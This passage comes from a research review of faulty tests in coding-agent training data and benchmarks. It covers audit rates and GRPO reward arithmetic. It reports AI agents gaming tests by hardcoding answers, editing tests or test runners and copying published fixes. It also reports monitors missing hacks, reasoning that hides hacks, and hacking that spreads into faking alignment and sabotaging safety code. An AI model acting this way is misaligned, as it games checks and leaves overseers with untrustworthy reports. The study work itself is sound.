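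About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and a task could have several of these problems. For example, an issue in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, reports that removing a permission that doesn't exist raises no error. The hidden test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which nobody could guess from the issue. The 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight once the statement included the message.

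Tests that reject correct fixes are most common among tasks that a model never solves. The researchers sampled 512 tasks for training, excluding those that the model always solved. Of the 77 tasks that it failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, a fault that no change to the task statement had repaired. The same was true of 20% of the 435 tasks that it solved sometimes. A task that looks too hard for a model is therefore more likely to have a faulty test than to be merely hard.

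Other evidence supports this contrast. Human annotators from a separate project, PAIChecker, had already marked tasks whose tests or reference fixes go beyond the issue. In the pool from which the sample was drawn, they had marked 61% of the never-solved tasks and 21% of the sometimes-solved ones. Two of the researchers also examined 45 of the disputed checks without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with all eight verdicts on never-solved tasks, but with only 25 of 37 on the others. The 74% therefore looks reliable, while the 20% may be too high. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld lowers the figures to 68% and 13%.

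A task counts among the 55% with a faulty test if a single reasonable patch fails, even if most correct patches pass. The figure is therefore not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. For 20 of the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, the researchers switched off the disputed checks and regraded the failed attempts from training, and 30% of them passed. That is a substantial share, but it applies only to tasks that the audit had already identified as faulty.

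OpenAI found the same problem in benchmarks in two 2026 audits. The February audit examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though people had screened it to remove such tasks. The 59.4% should not be applied to the other 362 tasks, because the SWE-Gym results suggest that faulty tests are more common among tasks that models often fail.

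METR's small check found one wrongly rejected patch in 27 issues. This rate differs from the share of tasks with unfair tests, because a task can have an unfair test even if the patches METR selected deserved to fail for other reasons.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July audit, which covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the task statements, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

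"Broken" tasks include those that can reject correct solutions and those that can accept wrong ones. The tests may require unstated details, the task statement may omit requirements or mislead, or the tests may be so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Reviewers disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be wrong patches that weak tests accepted, and others may be lucky guesses or solutions remembered from training.

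### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table collects the main results. "Models" means that language models made the final judgement, usually after running code.

| Audit | Unit counted | What counts as wrong | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | passing patch, excluding copies of the reference fix | wrong on a case in the issue | models | 6.9% |
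| Rajan, R2E-Gym | passing patch, excluding copies of the reference fix | wrong on a case in the issue | models | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | passing attempt | wrong on a case in the issue, after a stricter review | models | 2.3% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SWE-Gym | distinct passing patch | breaks existing behaviour | models | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, three collections | task | at least one plausible wrong patch passes | model | 30.0% |
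| Yao and colleagues, five benchmarks | passing attempt | violates a requirement of the task | models | 34.4% |
| Rajan, DeepSWE | passing patch | violates a stated requirement, after a stricter review | models | 0.9% |
| **False negatives** | | | | |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SWE-Gym | task | at least one reasonable patch fails | models; people checked a sample | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues, three collections | task | at least one correct patch fails | model | 17.6% |
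| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | task that models often fail | tests reject correct solutions | OpenAI | at least 59.4% |
| **Both kinds** | | | | |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | task | any of four defects | agents with a researcher; engineers | 27.4%; 34.1% |

The reported error rates depend most on whether an audit counts tasks or patches. Two of the audits cover R2E-Gym. Liu and colleagues found that a wrong patch can pass on 28% of its tasks, and Rajan found that 5.4% of its passing patches were wrong. Both figures can be right. If 28 of 100 tasks have weak tests, but only one in five passing patches on those tasks is wrong, then between 5% and 6% of all passing patches are wrong. The task rate measures how many tasks could accept a wrong patch during training, while the patch rate measures how many of the passing patches in one set of attempts were wrong.

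The measured share of tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch also depends on how hard someone searches for one. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it succeeded on 22.4%. With the same instructions and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. If a patch counts as wrong only when it behaves incorrectly on an input stated in the issue, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. A training run can make thousands of attempts at these tasks, so a brief audit may understate how often a model will eventually find a wrong patch that passes.

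Different methods can give very different rates even on the same patches. Yao and colleagues tried three methods on the 2,848 passing attempts from DeepSWE. SWE-ABS, which writes its tests in advance, rejected 8.6%. Their own audit of each attempt rejected 43.5%. A version that audits only a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others rejected 64.0%, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task statements.

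The two false-negative rates for training tasks also can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues put tasks whose tests check legitimate behaviour that the issue doesn't mention in a separate category, which contains another 6.9% of tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would generally count these as false negatives. Adding this category to Liu and colleagues' false negatives gives 24.5%, still less than half of the 55% for SWE-Gym. The remaining gap could come from differences between the collections or from a more thorough search, since the SWE-Gym audit examined each check in the tests individually.

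### When a different patch is also correct

Most of these audits use the reference fix to help decide what a correct program does. But developers write a reference fix to solve a problem, not to define every acceptable solution. In Rajan's figures for SWE-smith, 60.7% of patches behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, but the reviewing model judged only 6.9% wrong. Most of the differences were on inputs that the issue never described, like `1h90m` in the time-sheet example, where either result may be acceptable.

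Yao and colleagues had the same difficulty with PatchDiff. Human reviewers confirmed that 28.6% of the differing patches they examined were incorrect, but they could not judge most of the patches either way.

Careful reading doesn't always settle whether a test is fair. An issue in MONAI, a library for medical imaging, reports that the function `ToTensor()` mishandles arrays with zero dimensions, and illustrates the cause with the number 2. The hidden test also calls the function with the ordinary integer 5, so a patch that fixes only arrays fails. One family of models rated the test unfair because the issue reports a problem with arrays, while another rated it fair because the issue names the underlying cause and demonstrates it with an integer. A developer could have resolved the question in a sentence, but the task provides no way to ask one.

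For cases like this, Yao and colleagues treat the statement as unclear, and don't count the patches as wrong, if it doesn't mention a requirement and most of the models that passed the task ignore that requirement. In one DeepSWE task, a text window has a flag that records whether it is "following the end" of its contents. The statement doesn't define what the flag means when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 passing attempts in the audit used one meaning and the reference fix uses another, so the attempts aren't counted as wrong. By this standard, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have an unclear statement.

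The rule is sensible when both meanings are defensible, but it can also excuse a mistake just because many models make it. If most models fail to protect a search box from malicious input and the statement doesn't mention security, the omission counts as a defect in the statement. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise such a requirement and skip it anyway, because untested behaviour earns no reward.

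### How far to trust the models that judge

Running code can prove that two programs behave differently, but not which behaviour somebody wanted. In nearly all of these audits, a language model made that judgement, and the choice of model affected the results. Of the 1,854 passing patches from SWE-Gym, Claude labelled 38% incorrect and GPT labelled 59%. The published rate of incorrect patches is lower, at 26.1%, because it counts only those that both models labelled incorrect and for which a script demonstrated the damage. Another 37.3% remained undetermined, so the models jointly approved only a little over a third.

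Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that they are right if they all come from one company. All of Rajan's reviewers were Claude models, and a Claude model also wrote the scripts they relied on, so they may make the same mistakes. No person labelled any of the patches in his training-data audits. Judging whether a test is unfair seems easier than judging whether a passing patch is wrong. Claude and GPT flagged largely the same SWE-Gym tasks as having unfair tests, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but their kappa was only 0.50 on whether a passing patch is wrong.

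Human checks are rare and small. Two of the SWE-Gym researchers examined 15 patches that their audit had counted as false positives. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. If the same proportions held for all such patches, the rate would fall from 26.1% to between 17% and 21%. Any wrong patches among the undetermined ones would raise it again, but nobody has measured how many there are.

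## How do models learn to exploit the tests?

A wrong patch can pass the tests because of a simple oversight, like the version of `parse_duration` that fails on `2h`. Reward hacking is different because the same shortcut can work on many tasks, so training can teach the model to use it regularly.

The model can exploit the tests by writing code that recognises the tested inputs, altering the tests or the program that runs them, or finding and copying the published solution. Rewarding a copied solution teaches the model to search for answers rather than to program.

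Rajan found a wrong patch in training data that checked for a test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table, which is hard to explain as an oversight. Another, which sent a cookie to too many web addresses, could easily have been a mistake. Two things help distinguish exploits from mistakes: the record of the attempt, and whether the behaviour becomes more common as training goes on.

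### From a rare shortcut to a habit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows now and then. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in one attempt out of 100, and it always works. If GRPO samples a group of eight attempts per task, about 8% of the groups contain the shortcut at least once ($1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$). Over 1,000 tasks, GRPO can reward the shortcut in about 77 groups.

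How much GRPO rewards the shortcut depends on the other attempts. In its standard form, GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each attempt into a score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. If seven of the eight attempts pass, a shortcut among them scores 0.38, the same as each honest solution. If the shortcut is the only attempt that passes, it scores 2.65. The strongest encouragement therefore comes on tasks that the model otherwise fails. Some of these are too hard for it, and others have tests that reject correct solutions, like the one that demands the words "invalid duration".

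After such an update, the model takes the shortcut slightly more often, so the shortcut appears in more groups and earns more reward. The shortcut also has an advantage over honest work because it may pass the tests for two unrelated bugs whose correct fixes have little in common, so rewards from many tasks reinforce it. This can happen without the model wanting to deceive anyone. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loophole and enough optimisation are sufficient.

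### Revising a patch until it passes

Repeated testing can favour bad patches even without training. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote for 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Open issues rarely come with a test, so the same models generated one for each issue. When a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then graded the result with the benchmark's hidden tests.

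Before revision, 229 of Claude's patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. After revision, another 22 passed it, but 14 of these (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o's failure rates were 33.0% before revision and 59.1% among the patches that passed the generated test only after revision. Part of this difference must come from the issues themselves, since only patches that had failed were revised. Revision still helped a little, as Claude solved five more issues after subtracting two that it had solved before and then broke.

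Hiding the generated test didn't solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, without seeing the test or any diagnostic information, revision got 14 patches past the generated test instead of 22, and eight of those 14 failed the hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues also tried revealing the benchmark's real tests for each issue, but 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed them still broke existing behaviour covered by other tests.

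These are not rates of cheating. In one issue, Django's administration pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation. The generated test checked a single ordinary value. The revised patch displayed that value correctly, but it showed a placeholder for data that can't be written as JSON. The hidden test expects the data itself. A programmer who had only the generated test could have made the same mistake.

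When agents build entire programs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores can be much larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 such tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining and grouping tables separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, and giving the agents more rounds did not reliably close it.

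Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, because the specification says that the features will be used together. That definition is too broad, since someone can write two features in good faith that work alone but fail in combination. Their experiments produced at least one clear shortcut, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. But we can't tell from the size of the gap how common such shortcuts are.

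### When the tests contradict the request

Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by making a task impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed existing tests so that they contradict the task statement. In the time-sheet project, such a test might require `parse_duration("45m")` to return 46. The strict instructions told agents to follow the statement, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes under these instructions has therefore violated them.

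GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which one expected value in the tests had been changed. In another version of these tasks, where the tests also contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of 103 short programming problems with one changed value. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

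Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often models exploited the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 did so 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for a human reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, although the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, but didn't prevent the other shortcuts.

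These models, all from 2025, may behave this way partly because of faulty training tasks. More than half of the SWE-Gym tasks have a test that rejects at least one reasonable solution. A model trained on such tasks would earn more reward by following the tests rather than the task statement whenever it could see both. Zhong and colleagues did not train any models, so this explanation is a guess.

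Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, object that a user may want a wrong test corrected. Their benchmark has 154 hard programming problems, most of which can be solved honestly. Agents could read and edit the test files, and the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. They reviewed the solutions that language models or automatic checks had flagged. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests.

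| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote expected answers into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests or how they run | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Submitted a rule of thumb that is not a full solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A solution based on a rule of thumb might return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, and such a solution may just be a programmer's best effort. Three of Claude's solutions of this kind also passed the tests that the researchers had held back, so extra tests of the same kind do not catch all of them.

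The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem description or rejected some correct answers. Codex hardcoded expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the pattern fits the GRPO calculation, in which a shortcut receives the most reward when honest attempts fail.

The May 2026 edition adds Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, and finds no significant trend in hacking over time across all models, though hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. But newer models solve more of these problems without hacking, and Gabor and colleagues caution that the models may now hack on harder tasks instead.

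### Shortcuts in a real training set

*The Verification Horizon* contains the most detailed 2026 figures on which shortcuts models take. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, at its own training tasks. They had removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed. An attempt could show more than one of the behaviours below.

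| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

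Only the last two behaviours were associated with above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had reduced the advantage of the other shortcuts, and that the active search for a solution remained the harder problem.

The table supports the second part of that conclusion better than the first. Suppose honest work passes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Suppose also that a model tampers with tests only on hard tasks, and that tampering succeeds 40% of the time. Tampering then has a below-average pass rate, but it quadruples the chance of passing the tasks where the model tries it. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reward this tampering. The published figures compare each behaviour only with the average over all tasks, so they can't rule out this possibility.

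A behaviour can also receive a lot of reward without having an especially high success rate. About 15% of all attempts fitted the code to the visible tests and passed, accounting for roughly a quarter of all passes.

### Training with a behaviour monitor

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to the training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. The monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. Attempts that match a pattern receive a lower reward. An agent periodically reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones are added to the list.

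In a comparison run without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts. Late in training, the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut dropped sharply. The GRPO calculation predicts this growth in shortcut use, which did not occur in the run with the monitor.

The next table compares the two resulting models on three benchmarks. A clean pass is one the monitor did not flag, and a hacked pass is one it flagged. All numbers are percentages of attempts, and the last two columns show the total of clean and hacked passes.

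| Benchmark | Clean, without monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, without monitor | Hacked, with monitor | All passes, without monitor | All passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 | 65.0 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 77.8 | 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 | 66.3 | 23.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4 | 50.3 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 40.2 | 60.5 | 28.6 | 0.6 | 68.8 | 61.1 |

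On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But total passes fell from about 69% to 61%. A team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The averages also suggest that the extra clean passes came from the monitored model making many more honest attempts, since its success rate on those attempts was no higher. When the model trained without the monitor, about 38% of its attempts triggered the monitor, and about 65% of the rest passed. When it trained with the monitor, almost no attempts triggered it, and about 61% of the rest passed. The unmonitored model had apparently been taking shortcuts on many tasks it could have solved honestly. The comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model's honest attempts may have been at easier tasks.

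The main weakness of the result is that the same monitor penalises the model in training and decides which passes are clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise, passes that used it would count as clean. Regular updates to the list reduce this risk. The monitor may also flag legitimate work, since a programmer can have a good reason to read a project's history. The Qwen Team doesn't report an independent review of a sample of clean passes, which would show how many shortcuts remain. The clean rate also doesn't measure how many wrong patches pass the tests by accident.

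Other evidence suggests that monitors miss many violations. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older versions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial but realistic records, about half of which contained a hack. On a score that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, reached 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several.

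A monitor can't rely on a model's written reasoning either. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with a grader that had known weaknesses, and all four learned to exploit it. In two of them, the reasoning hid or disguised the hack in nearly every case, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which penalising models for disclosing their hacks taught the models to obscure them. The Qwen monitor inspects actions instead, and a model has to access the internet to copy a solution from it.

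### Does the habit spread?

Countdown-Code is an environment small enough for researchers to trace how a model learns to exploit tests. In each task, the model receives a few numbers and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by changing the test or the problem. Khalifa and colleagues check the arithmetic separately, so they know which passes are genuine.

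They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Filtering by test results is the usual way to select examples for fine-tuning, but it couldn't remove the hacks because they had passed.

When the researchers trained eight small models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini attempts before the reinforcement learning. After this, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its final attempts. The effect varied a lot between models, and Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, three small models generally started hacking sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks than when 5% were.

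The habit also appeared in a different kind of task. The researchers gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests each, and a language model judged whether each solution that passed them was a hack. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model had learned to disable the check in Countdown-Code, but its hacks on HumanEval consisted of writing the visible answers into the code, so it had evidently learned something more general than one trick.

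With the hacked examples removed before fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no hacking, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the problems without exploiting the tests, more than under any other condition. This also shows that the few hacked examples caused the hacking, rather than fine-tuning in general.

Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning was the next best method. Hacking fell below 20% and honest performance kept improving, even though a hack with the largest penalty still earned a reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for an honest failure. On HumanEval, the penalty reduced hacking from 38% to 15%, still well above the original 3%. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced honest solutions to zero.

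Countdown-Code makes the remedy look easier than it would be in a real project. The researchers could find every hacked example because arithmetic is easy to check, but a project's tests are often the only automatic check available. The models were also small, the hacks were blatant, and each task took a single turn. Many training set-ups hide the tests that grade the patch, which would block the particular shortcut that the models learned from o4-mini.

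A model can also pick up hacking from another model's solutions without further training. Hu and colleagues gave clean models a few passing solutions to other tasks as references, all written by a much weaker open model with 14 billion parameters that had learned to hack. With ten references, 84.9% of the solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 were confirmed hacks, along with 76.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% by Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% by GPT-5.5. If developers collect passing solutions from models influenced in this way as training examples, the hacks could enter the next model's data, as o4-mini's did.

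Two studies from 2025 suggest that the effect can extend beyond programming. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues) reports that models trained to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, most of the training examples were hacks written for the purpose, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a small share of hacks got into the training data by accident.

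Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues) is closer to ordinary practice, because the models learned to hack on coding tasks. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, these Claude models later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code meant for safety work, and pretended to share their developers' aims. In the set-up that Hu and colleagues adopted from this study, models first learn about the hacks from the prompt or from documents used in earlier training. This set-up therefore shows what can happen once a model knows a shortcut, not how often models discover one themselves.

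All of these experiments on whether bad behaviour spreads used shortcuts that a reader would recognise as cheating. A model rewarded for a function that can't read `2h` may learn to be careless about untested inputs, but that reward doesn't favour tampering or deception. The results therefore don't carry over to the more ordinary wrong patches in training data.

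## Do flawed tests produce a worse model?

A wrong test verdict does not always affect the model. GRPO scores an attempt by subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The damage therefore depends on the rewards the other attempts received.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at `parse_duration`, and that the only hidden tests are the ones on `45m` and `1h30m`. Two attempts are correct and pass. A third cannot read `2h`, but it passes too. The other five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$, so

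$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77.$$

Training therefore reinforces the wrong patch exactly as strongly as the two correct ones. A hidden test on `2h` would have given the wrong patch −0.58 and each correct one 1.73, so omitting it also weakens the reinforcement of correct code.

A false negative can produce the same numbers. In the earlier example of eight correct solutions, the three that happen to say "invalid duration" score 1.29 and the other five score −0.77. If the tests had passed all eight, the model would have learned nothing from this group.

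Flawed tests damage the model through groups in which some of the eight attempts pass and others fail. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group, so a test that no reasonable solution can pass wastes computing time but does not make the model worse. Wrong passes also have no effect if all eight attempts pass.

The two experiments on repository tasks described below use variants of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation. The scores in the first example then become 0.625 and −0.375, and the wrong patch still gets the same score as the correct ones.

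### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Much of the theory on faulty rewards assumes that the verifier errs at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate what happens under GRPO if it rejects a share $\delta_{FN}$ of correct attempts and accepts a share $\delta_{FP}$ of wrong ones. On average, correct attempts then score higher than wrong ones by

$$\frac{1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}}{\sigma},$$

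where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the numerator is positive, training moves in the right direction. If it is negative, training goes backwards.

By this measure, even mediocre tests are good enough. Take the earlier example of tests that accept 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, and suppose that 40% of the attempts are correct. The numerator is 0.85, and the gap between correct and wrong attempts is 1.71, compared with 2.04 for perfect tests. The model should still learn the right thing, but more slowly.

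Researchers can correct for random grading errors if they know the error rates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), models trained on mathematics problems with a grader that wrongly rewarded 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 20% of correct ones. One correction replaces each reward $R$ with $(R - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1 - 0.2)$, which is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect grader. With corrections like this, the models performed nearly as well as those trained without grading errors.

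However, unit test errors aren't random. The function that cannot read `2h` passes every time, so its undeserved reward never averages out, and the correction would give it 1.29 on every attempt.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied repeated errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can always check, and built specific faults into the grader. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting mathematics, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as with a perfect grader. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, it soon rewarded nearly every attempt, and the models stopped improving too early.

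The worst result came from a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program and invent its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models only stopped improving, because they could put the word in front of a real calculation. The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, since even a grader with few errors at first could cause a collapse once the model had learned what triggered those errors.

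These results may not carry over to software projects. The models could avoid the false negatives because the same format caused all of them. In coding tasks, one test requires a certain error message and another a certain private function, so avoiding one false negative doesn't help with the next. The false positives were also unusual in that one word worked on every problem.

### Training on tasks with fairer tests

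Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed their audit of SWE-Gym with a controlled training experiment, published in November 2026. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on four different sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set kept the statements and tests as they were.
- The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit.
- The filtered set was the original one with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced by tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved. This is a common precaution that requires no reading of the tests.
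- The last set was the audited one with new tests against false positives.

The untrained model never solved 77 tasks in each set and sometimes solved 435. Its pass rates on these tasks were similar, at 48.3% for the original set and 49.8% for the audited set. Each set was used for three training runs of 80 updates, with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks whose repositories do not appear in the training data, with standard deviations over the three runs.

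| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 2.2 |

A model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than one trained on the original tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the model trained on the original tasks did no better than the untrained model.

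This is fairly good evidence for one model and one collection. The results of the audited and original runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, the three audited runs gained between 2.8 and 5.1 points and the three original runs between 0.4 and 2.3. If the two sets were equally good, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs by chance one time in 20.

The difference also grew during training. The researchers used 100 development tasks to choose the best version of each model, and on these tasks the two groups of models had similar scores for the first 40 updates. The models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

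The experiment mostly shows the benefit of replacing flawed tasks rather than repairing them. The two sets share 314 tasks, and only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired statement. The replacements may also have been better in ways unrelated to their tests. On the other hand, the original set was cleaner than an ordinary collection, because the researchers had already removed duplicates, unclear statements and pull requests that people had marked as defective.

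In two other experiments, removing tasks whose statement and tests don't match also helped. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an agent explore each task and judge whether its statement was clear and whether its tests checked what the statement required. On tasks that people had labelled, the agent was better at judging the statements than the tests. A Qwen-Turbo model trained on the tasks that passed this filter did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gain may come from clearer statements, since the filter also removed tasks with unclear ones.

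Liu and colleagues compared 7,500 tasks that passed their audit with 7,500 others, nearly all of which had failed it. Qwen3.5-4B trained on the passing tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. But a set made up almost entirely of rejected tasks is worse than any a developer would normally use, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of filtering. Tests that accept wrong patches were also only one of several reasons the audit rejected tasks.

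### Which unfair tests affect the model

The filtered set did not help because never-solved tasks have almost no effect on training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined the three runs on the original set, which contained 3,840 groups of eight attempts. GRPO can learn only from groups with both passes and failures, and 2,365 groups had both.

The 57 never-solved tasks with a test that rejects correct fixes supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups GRPO could learn from, because the attempts kept failing. Another 85 tasks that had such a test but were sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups GRPO could learn from, or 12.2% counting only the tasks that both auditing model families labeled unfair.

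Dropping the never-solved tasks therefore removes 40% of the tasks with unfair tests but only 4% of the groups through which those tests affect the model. In runs on the filtered set, the share of groups with no successful attempts fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, but tasks with unfair tests still supplied 19.9% of the groups with both successful and failed attempts.

A single run pulled down the filtered set's average by losing 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4, so the experiment can't rule out that the filter helps a little. But the audited set beat the filtered set by 3.1 points on average, and by at least 1.6 no matter which run is left out.

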